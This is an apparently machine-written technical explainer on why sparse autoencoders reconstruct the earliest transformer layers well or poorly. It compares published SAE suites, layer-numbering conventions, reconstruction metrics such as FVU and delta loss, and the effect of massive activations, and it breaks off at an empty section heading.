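# Why the earliest transformer layers resist sparse decomposition, and when they do not

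## What the first layers hold and how a sparse autoencoder describes them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its predictions from them. The individual numbers are rarely meaningful on their own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit of a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction will match something a person can name.

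Researchers often apply SAEs deep inside a model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a layer three quarters of the way through one model and five sixths of the way through others. Published measurements only partly support the expectation that the earliest layers, meaning the embedding output and the first few transformer blocks, should be easy for SAEs because the model has done little to the text by then. Several sets of SAEs rebuild the embedding almost perfectly but do worse a few blocks later. Explaining that drop requires knowing what the activations contain at each early point and what the scores measure.

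### From text to the residual stream

GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers have studied for years, is a convenient example. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers, 12 blocks, and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*. A token is a unit of the vocabulary, often a word or a piece of a word (a subword).

The tokenizer cuts the text "Hello world" into two tokens and replaces them with the numbers 15496 and 995. It treats a space as part of the word that follows, so putting a space before "Hello" changes the first number to 18435. The two versions of "Hello" are separate vocabulary entries, and the model can learn only through training that they mean the same thing.

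The model then looks up each number in a table with one row per token. Row 995 is the token embedding of " world", a list of 768 numbers that is the same in every text. GPT-2 has another table for positions, and it adds the row for the second position to the row for " world". The sum, x⁰, is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every later part of the model adds its output. At this point the vector contains only the token's identity and its place in the text, so it has no information about "Hello".

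A token embedding does more than identify its token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer with no blocks, which must predict the next token from the current one alone. The best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In a full-sized model, the embedding also has a direct path to the output that helps approximate these frequencies, so training has a reason to give similar embeddings to tokens with similar successors.

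Each block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. At " world", each of its heads computes a weight for every position up to and including its own, applies a linear map to the stream at each of those positions, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The combined output of the heads goes into the stream:

x_mid = x⁰ + Attention(x⁰ at this and earlier positions)

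The vector at " world" can now contain information about "Hello". GPT-2 attends only backwards, so the stream at "Hello" receives nothing from " world" in this block or any later one.

The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream:

x¹ = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

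Here the mixture of "Hello" and " world" can turn into something new, such as a direction that is active for the phrase and for neither word alone. When the tokens are pieces of one word, this step contributes to detokenization, the process by which early layers combine subwords into representations of whole words. (Each sublayer actually works on a rescaled copy of the stream, a detail that the equations leave out. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full version.)

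Each sublayer adds its output to what was already in the stream, so the vector x¹ is the sum of a token embedding, a position vector, an attention output and an MLP output. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. An SAE at the embedding output therefore has to describe only the token embedding and the position vector, while an SAE one block later also has to describe the attention and MLP outputs, which depend on the surrounding text.

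### Position: added at the start or applied inside attention

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 absolute positions and adds it to the token's embedding before the first block. Any token can occur at any position, so this sum can take about 51 million different values.

Most newer models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use rotary encoding, which does not change the embedding output. Inside each attention head, the model computes a query vector at the position gathering information and a key vector at each position it might gather from. The dot product of query and key determines the attention weight. Rotary encoding groups the numbers in these vectors into pairs and turns each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle that grows with position. If a pair turns by θ per position, the query at position m has turned by mθ and the key at position n by nθ, so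 their contribution to the dot product depends on position only through the difference (m − n)θ. In the equations in *Translution* (2025), queries and keys rotate, the value vectors that supply the content do not, and no position vector is added to the input. The rotation differs from pair to pair, so dimensions differ in how they respond to distance, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates.

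The difference is large for an SAE because the embedding output in a rotary model takes exactly one value per vocabulary entry. Position affects the residual stream only from the first attention sublayer onward, and only indirectly, through the information the heads gather. The positional structure in GPT-2's embedding output therefore has no counterpart in Gemma's.

### Which layer is layer 0?

Papers number layers differently. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, x⁰ is the embedding, and Hugging Face software also puts the embedding output first in its list of hidden states. In *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, layer 0 is the output of the first block. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbering for Alibaba's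 Qwen3 models.

In a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, which Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, layer 0 is by contrast the embedding output, before any block has run. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, an entry on a website for browsing SAEs, lists the location of "Layer 0" as blocks.0.hook_resid_pre. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, a software guide, defines "resid_pre" as the residual stream entering a block and "resid_post" as the stream leaving it.

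Layer n in Gemma Scope corresponds to layer n + 1 in Bloom's numbering, and comparing results without converting can make them seem to disagree when they don't. He et al. find that their SAEs preserve the model's performance well in the first two layers and markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, which would be layers 3 to 5 in Bloom's numbering. Both Bloom and He et al. report good results for "layer 0", but Bloom's layer 0 is the bare embedding, while He et al.'s is a vector that has already passed through attention and an MLP.

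The layer number alone also doesn't specify which vector the SAE reconstructs. Lieberum and colleagues train separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each block, so "layer 0 of Gemma 2" could refer to any of these three vectors.

### Sparse coding and superposition

SAEs rest on a hypothesis about how models store information. Bricken and colleagues write it as

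x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each direction dᵢ belongs to one feature, a property of the input that the model represents. The number fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in the activation x, and b is a constant. The sparse-coding part of the hypothesis is that there are very many features but only a few are active at a time.

There may well be more features than the vector has dimensions, and storing them all anyway is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored extra features in directions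 that overlapped. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so this causes little error. GPT-2's stream has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly so. Superposition can occur in word embeddings as well as in later layers.

Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models really consist of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact. Their caution is worth keeping, because an SAE will produce a list of directions either way.

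### The autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The encoder computes one number for each of the SAE's units, called latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction (a column of the matrix W_dec) by that number and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Lieberum and colleagues use the word "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the model's features, which a latent may or may not match. The number of latents is the dictionary width. Bloom used about 25,000 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million.

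Training minimises the squared error plus, in most versions, a charge for using latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sparsity penalty)

The function σ and the penalty together enforce sparsity, and three designs are common. An L1 SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the activations, which switches weak latents off but also shrinks the ones that stay on. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a threshold that it learns for each latent, leaves larger ones unchanged, and pays a penalty for the number of active latents. (Transcoders, a related design, predict an MLP's output from its input where an SAE rebuilds its own input.)

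### Scoring a reconstruction

Papers on SAEs often report three measures. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. Delta loss is the rise in the model's own prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

A toy case shows how the first two work. The activation is x = (3, 5), and the dictionary has three latents with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The mean activation and the decoder's constant are both zero.

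If the SAE may use only one latent, its best choice is d₃ with an activation of 5.8, which gives x̂ = (3.48, 4.64). The squared error is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. Predicting the mean would give an error of 3² + 5² = 34. For this token the count that enters L0 is 1 and the FVU is 0.36/34, or about 1%. (An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 would pull the activation down from 5.8 to 5.6, which is the shrinkage at work.)

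The SAE can rebuild x exactly with two active latents in more than one way. Activations of (0, 1, 5) and (3, 5, 0) both give an FVU of zero. TopK with k = 2 does not favor either code, while an L1 penalty favors the first because its activations sum to 6 rather than 8. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the same ambiguity in real models, where TopK SAEs trained from different random starts rebuilt one dominant direction out of different latents. A perfect reconstruction score therefore may not show which decomposition is right, or whether any is.

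FVU is usually the total error over a dataset divided by the total variance. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that the value exceeds 1 when the SAE does worse than that. Many papers report the complement, variance explained. Some compute a different quantity under the same name. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), for example, takes a ratio for each data point and then averages the ratios.

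That choice can change the score substantially. If the toy example also includes a smaller vector, with a squared distance from the mean of 2 and a squared error of 1, pooling the two vectors gives 1.36/36, or about 4% unexplained. Averaging their separate ratios gives about 26%. The pooled score mostly reflects the large vector. Directions with large variance dominate the score in the same way. Delisle and Tan report SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained when the single direction of greatest variance is excluded.

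Delta loss can't be shown with a toy example because measuring it requires running a model. Replacing GPT-2 small's embedding output with Bloom's reconstruction raises the model's loss on ordinary text from about 3.3 to 3.32, a delta loss of roughly 0.02. Unlike FVU, delta loss reflects whether later layers depend on the part that the SAE got wrong. In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU for the residual stream and the sublayer outputs, but consistently higher delta loss for the stream. They conjecture that small errors in the stream do more damage because it carries everything later layers receive from earlier ones.

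### Bad reconstruction and empty reconstruction

"This layer resists sparse decomposition" can mean that an SAE reconstructs the layer's activations poorly, with higher FVU or delta loss than at other layers for the same L0 and dictionary width. L0 must be the same because allowing more active latents generally lowers the error.

It can also mean that the SAE reconstructs the layer well but with latents that reveal little. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which can match every vector exactly by having a latent for each. They call the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The embedding output of a rotary model comes close to this with a finite dictionary. One latent per vocabulary entry would give an L0 of 1, an FVU of zero and a delta loss of zero, but the dictionary would be a copy of the embedding table.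 In GPT-2, one latent for each token and one for each position would do the same with 51,281 latents and an L0 of 2. Neither dictionary would show what "king" and "queen" have in common, although directions for gender and royalty are a classic finding in word embeddings.

Good scores at the embedding are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found features there. Bricken and colleagues also ask that people be able to describe when each latent is active and how it affects later computation, and that the latents together account for much of what the layer does. In practice, these demands can conflict with low reconstruction error. Bloom observes that latents active on more than 1% of tokens, or more than 10%, help reconstruction immensely but generally seem uninterpretable. In earlier training runs, such latents had produced "deceptively good looking statistics".

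## Reconstruction quality layer by layer in published dictionaries

A clean test of whether the earliest layers are hard for SAEs would vary only the layer, hold the site, dictionary width and L0 fixed, and report the error at each layer. Few published suites do all of this. Several cover every layer of a model but plot the results without listing the values, and in the oldest suite L0 changes with depth.

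That oldest set is Bloom's, from early 2024, which has 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small and a reconstruction score for every layer. Later that year, Lieberum and colleagues covered Gemma 2, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 256 SAEs. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines the MLPs of Pythia, a family of open research models. In 2026, He, Wang and colleagues (a different He) published a suite for Qwen3. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) covers a model outside language, which reads a patient's medical record as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and predicts what comes next.

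Each layer number in the table is the number of blocks that have run, so 0 is the embedding output and 1 is what the Gemma, Llama and Qwen papers call layer 0. The delta losses for GPT-2 are calculated by subtracting the model's normal loss, which Bloom gives as 3.3. Because that figure is rounded, all of them could be off by up to 0.05 in the same direction, but this doesn't affect the differences between layers. The two percentages for the clinical model are for outpatient and intensive-care records.

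| Model | Site | Blocks run | Width | L0 | Variance unexplained | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 0 | 24,576 | 12.2 | 0.85% | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 1 | 24,576 | 14.7 | 1.63% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 2 | 24,576 | 18.8 | 1.93% | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 3 | 24,576 | 25.8 | 3.03% | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 4 | 24,576 | 33.1 | 4.23% | 0.14 |
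| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 5 | 24,576 | 43.6 | 5.10% | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 7 | 24,576 | 57.3 | 6.92% | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 9 | 24,576 | 71.1 | 7.95% | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 10 | 24,576 | 53.8 | 8.88% | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small | residual stream | 11 | 24,576 | 59.2 | 6.70% | 0.27 |
| Clinical model | residual stream | 0 | 3,072 | 16 | 0.0% / 0.0% | – |
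| Clinical model | residual stream | 1 | 3,072 | 16 | 2.8% / 1.6% | – |
| Clinical model | residual stream | 2 | 3,072 | 16 | 7.3% / 4.8% | – |
| Clinical model | residual stream | 3 | 3,072 | 16 | 10.9% / 8.1% | – |
| Clinical model | residual stream | 4 | 3,072 | 16 | 12.6% / 9.0% | – |
| Clinical model | residual stream | 6 | 3,072 | 16 | 15.2% / 10.5% | – |
| Clinical model | residual stream | 8, then final normalisation | 3,072 | 16 | 14.0% / 11.6% | – |
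| Qwen3-1.7B | residual stream, MLP output | 1–2 | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | low | small |
| Qwen3-1.7B | residual stream, MLP output | 3–5 | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | low | markedly larger |
| Qwen3-1.7B | residual stream, MLP output | 6–28 | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | low | shrinks gradually |
| Llama-3.1-8B | residual stream | 16 | 128K | 50 | – | 0.162 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | residual stream, MLP and attention outputs | spread over the whole model | 16K–131K | several per layer | varies smoothly | varies smoothly |
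| Pythia 70M to 410M | MLP input and output | every MLP | 33K–66K | 32 | highest in middle layers | highest in middle layers |

Rows for the same model and site are roughly comparable, although L0 varies across the GPT-2 rows. The table does not support comparisons between models, because their rows also differ in width, sparsity and often site.

### The embedding is the easiest point

Two of these models have an SAE on the embedding output, and in both it has the lowest error of its set. The GPT-2 SAE leaves 0.85% of the variance unexplained with about 12 active latents per token. (Bloom gives its L0 as 12.24 in the table but 5 in the written summary. If 5 is right, the result is even better.) The clinical model's SAE has a perfect score to three decimal places on both datasets.

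The clinical score provides almost no evidence that the SAE has found anything. The model's vocabulary has only 220 or 239 tokens, depending on the dataset, and the SAE has 3,072 latents, so it could easily give each token its own latent. As one would expect, Sainsbury and colleagues found that 45.7% of the latents at this point in the model respond to a single type of token on the outpatient data, compared with only 0.5% after six blocks.

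GPT-2's score is more informative because its SAE can't be a copy of the embedding table. It has 24,576 latents for 50,257 tokens, and about a fifth of them never activate. The SAE could still give each of the most common tokens its own latent and reconstruct the rest less well.

Sainsbury and colleagues also trained their SAEs from three different random starts and looked for latents that pointed in nearly the same direction each time (a cosine similarity above 0.7). They found such matches for 42.3% of latents at the embedding, 24.1% after three blocks and 21.0% after six. Even at the embedding, where reconstruction is perfect, more than half of the dictionary depends on the random start.

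This is the only evidence at the embedding, and it comes from one old language model and one tiny medical one. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues list only sites inside or after a block. The suites for Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 are limited in the same way, as is the successor suite for Google's Gemma 3 models, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. All of these models use rotary encoding, so a sufficiently wide SAE would reconstruct their embedding output trivially. None of these papers reports how well a narrower SAE would do.

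### Error rises as soon as the blocks start to run

In GPT-2, unexplained variance nearly doubles after one block, from 0.85% to 1.63%. It then rises, usually by between half a percentage point and one point per block, to 8.88% after ten blocks. L0 also rises over most of this stretch, from 12 at the embedding to 71 after nine blocks, so tighter sparsity doesn't explain the increase in error.

L0 climbs because Bloom trained every SAE with the same sparsity penalty, λ = 0.00008, while GPT-2's activation vectors get longer with depth. Bloom credits Georg Lang with pointing out the consequence. Suppose that a vector x becomes c times longer, and that the reconstruction and the latent activations grow with it. The training loss becomes

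‖cx − cx̂‖² + λ·c·(f₁ + f₂ + …) = c²·[‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/c)·(f₁ + f₂ + …)]

The constant factor c² doesn't change which solution is best, but λ has become λ/c, so training on vectors twice as long is the same as training on the original ones with half the penalty. As Bloom remarks, the later SAEs reconstructed worse even though they had more freedom to use latents. At equal L0, the gap between the early and late layers would presumably be wider than the table shows.

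The fixed width may pull in the opposite direction. Between 17% and 20% of latents are dead in the first three SAEs, and none are from layer 6 on, which looks like a dictionary with room to spare early in the model and none later. The training report that accompanies Bloom's post, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, suggests that the later layers may need larger dictionaries. Some of the apparent decline with depth could therefore come from giving every layer the same number of latents. (The counts of dead latents are themselves a little suspect, since Bloom discovered after the release that the code for reviving dead latents had a bug.)

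The early layers' good reconstruction scores may also be due partly to undesirable latents. According to the same training report, the very frequently active latents that inflate these scores no longer appear after layer 5.

The clinical model gives a cleaner comparison because its SAEs all have the same width and use TopK activation with exactly 16 active latents. Unexplained variance on the outpatient data rises from zero to 2.8%, 7.3% and 10.9% over the first three blocks, then levels off. On both datasets, about 70% of the total rise occurs by the end of the third block. The figure for GPT-2 is 27%, but L0 was also rising there.

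Sainsbury and colleagues also varied the settings after the sixth block, where the outpatient error is highest. Enlarging the dictionary from 1,536 latents to 6,144 barely helped, reducing unexplained variance from 15.8% to 14.9%. Doubling the number of active latents from 16 to 32 reduced it from 15.2% to 6.1%, slightly better than the 7.3% that an SAE with 16 active latents achieves after the second block. In this model, vectors after six blocks can still be decomposed, but they need roughly twice as many active latents as vectors after two blocks for a similar score.

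That is also a reason not to read too much into an error curve drawn at a single L0. An SAE limited to 16 latents might do well at the input simply because the input needs few latents. The curve would then measure how many things the model represents at each depth, and no layer would be especially resistant to sparse coding.

### Does reconstruction recover near the end?

Sainsbury and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve, with near-perfect reconstruction at the input, a trough after six blocks and a partial recovery towards the output. The outpatient data only just fit this description. Explained variance starts at 1.000, falls to a minimum of 0.848 and recovers to 0.860 by the end.

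In the intensive-care data, explained variance is 0.895 after six blocks, 0.891 after seven, 0.886 after eight and 0.884 after the final normalisation. It falls at every step, so the authors' label of "trough" for layer 6 is wrong for this dataset. A curve that drops steeply and then flattens describes both datasets better than a U does.

In GPT-2, explained variance also recovers late, from 91.12% after ten blocks to 93.30% after eleven. Some of this gain may come from the rise in L0 from 54 to 59 between the two SAEs. More importantly, the effect on the model's predictions gets worse over the same step despite the better reconstruction, with delta loss rising from 0.22 to 0.27.

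In these two models, reconstruction seems to get harder as blocks add to the residual stream, quickly in one model and gradually in the other, rather than being hard in the middle and easy at both ends. This does not bear directly on the earliest layers, but it affects how to describe them, because the second pattern would make them one of two favourable regions.

### A jump in loss after the third block

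GPT-2's delta loss doesn't follow its unexplained variance. Delta loss barely rises after the first block, reaches 0.07 after the second, and jumps to 0.18 after the third, the largest step between neighbouring layers in Bloom's set. It then drops to 0.14 and stays at 0.14 or 0.15 through the ninth block, while unexplained variance nearly doubles.

He, Wang and colleagues report that their SAEs perform worse in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 blocks, then gradually improve over layers 5 to 27. This drop also starts at the output of the third block (layer 2).

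Sparsity can't explain this pattern, because He, Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs with the same target L0s, 80 and 160, at every layer. They report the pattern for the residual stream and the MLP output, but describe no such early fall for the attention outputs, which are harder to replace without damage overall.

The fall appears only in delta loss. Variance explained stays high at both sites throughout the model, so that score alone doesn't reveal the problem in layers 2 to 4. The two scores can diverge when a few massive activations dominate the variance and hide errors in the rest, as Delisle and Tan describe in Qwen-2.5-7B. He, Wang and colleagues don't test whether this is the cause in Qwen3-1.7B.

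They suggest that the first layers hold simple local features and that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more strongly, but they do not test this possible explanation experimentally. They do argue that the pattern is probably a property of the model's computation, because it appears in both the residual stream and the MLP output.

This argument is weaker than it seems because the MLP output is part of the residual stream, so the two sites aren't independent. If the MLP in layer 2 wrote something unusual that SAEs reconstruct badly, that alone would lower reconstruction quality at both sites. The agreement between the sites makes a training accident in one SAE a less likely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish a stage of general mixing from one unusual MLP.

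The match with GPT-2 is also limited evidence. Bloom released one SAE per layer, and without repeated training runs we can't tell how much of a step of 0.11 is due to chance. After the step, GPT-2 shows a small correction and then a plateau, rather than a slow recovery. For the larger Qwen3-4B, He, Wang and colleagues describe the ranking of the sites as consistent with the smaller model, with attention outputs the worst, but they don't say that the fall in layers 2 to 4 happens again.

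### Larger suites report no early collapse

Lieberum and colleagues used the design best suited to this question. They rescaled the activations at each site to have an average squared length of 1, which removes the problem Lang noticed with a fixed penalty in GPT-2. They then trained several SAEs for each layer with different sparsity penalties, so readers can compare the error of two layers at the same L0. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

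However, the comparison samples layers at roughly even intervals, out of 26 in one model and 42 in the other. Such a sample would show a broad collapse in the early layers, but it could miss a dip three layers wide, like the one in Qwen3-1.7B. The Gemma result is therefore good evidence that early layers don't resist sparse decomposition in general, but weaker evidence against a narrow dip somewhere near the third block.

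The data also differ. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the tokens that mark the start and end of a text from both training and evaluation, while He, Wang and colleagues describe no such filter for Qwen3. If a few unusual positions cause the damage in layers 2 to 4, this difference could explain why only one suite has a dip, but that is only a guess until somebody evaluates both in the same way.

He, Shu and colleagues trained SAEs on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using dictionaries of 32K and 128K latents and allowing 50 active latents at every layer. They don't single out any early layer as difficult. The only layer they flag is the last, where SAEs trained on the base model transfer poorly to Meta's instruction-tuned version.

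To calculate their variance figures, they divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the mean, so an SAE scores higher for reproducing a vector that is the same for every token. The figures therefore don't equal one minus FVU as other papers define it. Their delta loss doesn't have this problem. With the wider dictionary, it is 0.162 for the residual stream after 16 blocks.

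Existing SAEs could settle whether the dip near the third block is general. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer and sublayer of the Gemma 3 models, with 16K and 256K latents and target L0 values of 10 and 100. They replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that grows with the squared distance between L0 and its target, which keeps L0 nearly the same at every depth. These SAEs cover everything needed for the clean test described at the start of this section except the embedding output.

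The more detailed part of the suite is less useful here. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with a finer range of widths and sparsities, up to a million latents, at four points in each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. In the largest model, the earliest of these is layer 16. Lieberum and colleagues similarly trained million-latent SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of the smaller Gemma 2 model. Concentrating computing power on these layers is sensible if one expects the interesting features to be in the middle, but it leaves the early layers with the coarsest coverage.

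He, Wang and colleagues did the reverse for Qwen3-8B and have so far trained SAEs only for layers 0 to 8 of the residual stream. These SAEs have 65K latents and an L0 of 160. They cover the same layers in which reconstruction gets worse and then starts to improve in Qwen3-1.7B, but the published evaluation includes only the two smaller models.

### MLP and attention outputs follow their own patterns

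An SAE on a sublayer's output reconstructs only what that component has just computed, while one on the residual stream must also reconstruct the token embedding and everything that earlier blocks have added. There is no reason to assume that the two tasks get harder at the same depth.

Farnik and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on the input and output of each MLP in three Pythia models. Besides the usual reconstruction error, they penalised the connections between the two sets of latents, so that each output latent would depend on only a few input latents. With 32 active latents on each side, both reconstruction and the model's predictions were generally better in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. The SAE on the MLP's input consistently did better than the one on its output.

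When Farnik and colleagues increased the extra penalty, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. They used the same penalty strength at every layer for their layer-by-layer comparison and speculate that each layer needs its own tuning. A strength that happens to suit the first and last MLPs better than the middle ones would produce the same curve.

Still, results from a suite without this penalty offer some support. In Qwen3-4B, He, Wang and colleagues found notably lower explained variance for MLP outputs in the intermediate layers than elsewhere, using 16K latents, 80 of them active. They suggest that these MLPs compute more entangled features. The sparsity, width and model all differ from the Pythia experiments, so only the general pattern across layers agrees. In both cases, the MLP outputs that are hardest to reconstruct on the variance measure are in the middle of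 the model, not at the start.

The clearest failure of reconstruction in an early layer is at the attention output of layer 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, where the SAE with 65K latents explains relatively little of the variance at both levels of sparsity. He, Wang and colleagues call this an outlier and suggest that attention patterns are less stable in an early transitional stage, so a larger dictionary mostly makes training harder.

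The second half of that explanation is more convincing than the first. The outlier appears in the wider dictionary but not in the one with 16K latents, which reconstructs the same vectors. Wider SAEs normally reconstruct better at the same L0, as results from both the Gemma 2 and Llama suites show. When a wider SAE does worse, poor training is a more likely cause than the layer itself.

The ranking of the sites also differs between suites. Residual stream SAEs had the highest delta loss in Gemma 2, but in Llama-3.1-8B they are generally the best on every measure, including delta loss. He, Shu and colleagues conjecture that single components write only small fractions of some features, which an SAE trained on one component would treat as noise. In both Qwen3 models, the attention output SAEs do worst.

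Some of this disagreement may come from where each team measured. Lieberum and colleagues took the attention output before the matrix that combines the heads, and He, Wang and colleagues took it afterwards. Results also differ on which method works better. Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raise the loss of Gemma 2 2B more than SAEs on the MLP outputs do at equal L0, the opposite of an earlier finding on GPT-2 small. They list the model, the activation function, training details and coding errors as possible reasons. A claim that layer 2 is hard to reconstruct may not carry over to another model, even if it specifies the site.

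### Where the difficulty lies

None of these suites reports its worst results at the embedding output or after the first block. Reconstruction becomes harder just after the embedding, once an SAE also has to describe what attention and the MLPs have added, and in the two models with a number for every layer it mostly gets harder with depth. The one sizeable early problem is in Qwen3-1.7B, where reconstructions taken after the third, fourth and fifth blocks explain most of the variance but do unusual damage to the model's predictions, as measured by delta loss. GPT-2 has a smaller jump at the same point, but the evidence from Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1 gives no sign that the problem is general. Judged by reconstruction, the early layers as a whole do not resist sparse decomposition, and the case for a narrow region of difficulty near the third block depends on delta loss.

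## How the choice of metric changes the comparison between layers

In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs explain most of the variance at the same layers where their delta loss jumps, so at least one of the two metrics must be a poor measure of difficulty there. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the more doubtful one, because in many models, starting within a few blocks of the embedding, most of the variance lies in a single direction that SAEs reconstruct easily. From that point on, a low FVU is weak evidence that the SAE reconstructs the rest of the vector well.

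### How an early MLP creates a dominant direction

Massive activations are extremely large values that a few tokens acquire in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, describe tokens, including the first token of every text, whose activation vectors are ten to a hundred times longer than any other token's. According to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), the large values emerge abruptly in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the fourth layer of the 13B version, then barely change until the last few layers.

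In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the large values to one or two early MLPs in each model. These are in the second block of Llama 2 7B, the fourth and fifth blocks of Qwen2.5-7B, and the seventh block of Qwen3-8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to a single MLP. Later sublayers typically add values two or three orders of magnitude smaller to the same coordinates, so the large values stay in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels them by adding their negatives.

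The MLPs in these models multiply two functions of their input together. For the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues show that the output in coordinate k is roughly

output_k ≈ λ_k·(s · h)²

Here h is the rescaled input, λ_k is an unusually large constant, and s is a direction that nearly all the affected coordinates share. A token whose input aligns with s gets huge values in all of those coordinates at once. Because the λ_k are constants, the ratios between these values are always nearly the same, so the MLP is adding a multiple of one fixed vector.

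That vector tends to become the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, even though few tokens contain much of it. Suppose that out of 100 tokens, one has an activation of length 100 and the rest have activations of length 1. The long activation contributes 10,000 to the total squared length, and the other 99 together contribute 99.

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance at every depth of Pythia-160M. The share is 5% at the embedding, then 10%, 21%, 59% and 93% after the first four blocks, and it stays above 87% through the ninth. In three untrained copies of the model, it never exceeds about 5%, so the dominant direction comes from training.

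### What this does to FVU

The reconstruction error e = x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of e. Write E₁ and E_c for the average squared error along PC1 and outside it, and V₁ and V_c for the corresponding variances. PC1's share of the variance is w₁ = V₁/(V₁ + V_c). Then

FVU_total = (E₁ + E_c)/(V₁ + V_c)

= w₁·(E₁/V₁) + (1 − w₁)·(E_c/V_c)

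= w₁·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁)·FVU_content

Content FVU is the share of variance outside PC1 that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose it is 0.20 at both an early and a middle layer, and both SAEs reconstruct PC1 exactly. If PC1 holds 5% of the variance at the early layer (w₁ = 0.05), total FVU there is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If PC1 holds 97% at the middle layer (w₁ = 0.97), total FVU there is 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006. Total FVU is then about thirty times higher at the early layer, even though both SAEs reconstruct the variance outside PC1 equally well.

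The first share matches the embedding of Pythia-160M, and the second matches what Delisle and Tan found in the middle of GPT-2. The assumption about PC1 is also nearly true, since error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error in their SAEs. Total FVU therefore understates content FVU by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁).

This bias favors layers with massive activations, usually those in the middle of the model. It can't explain why error in GPT-2 rises after the embedding, because it would make the error appear to fall. If Bloom's scores include the first position of each text, the true rise in content error is steeper than his table shows.

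### Leaving PC1 out

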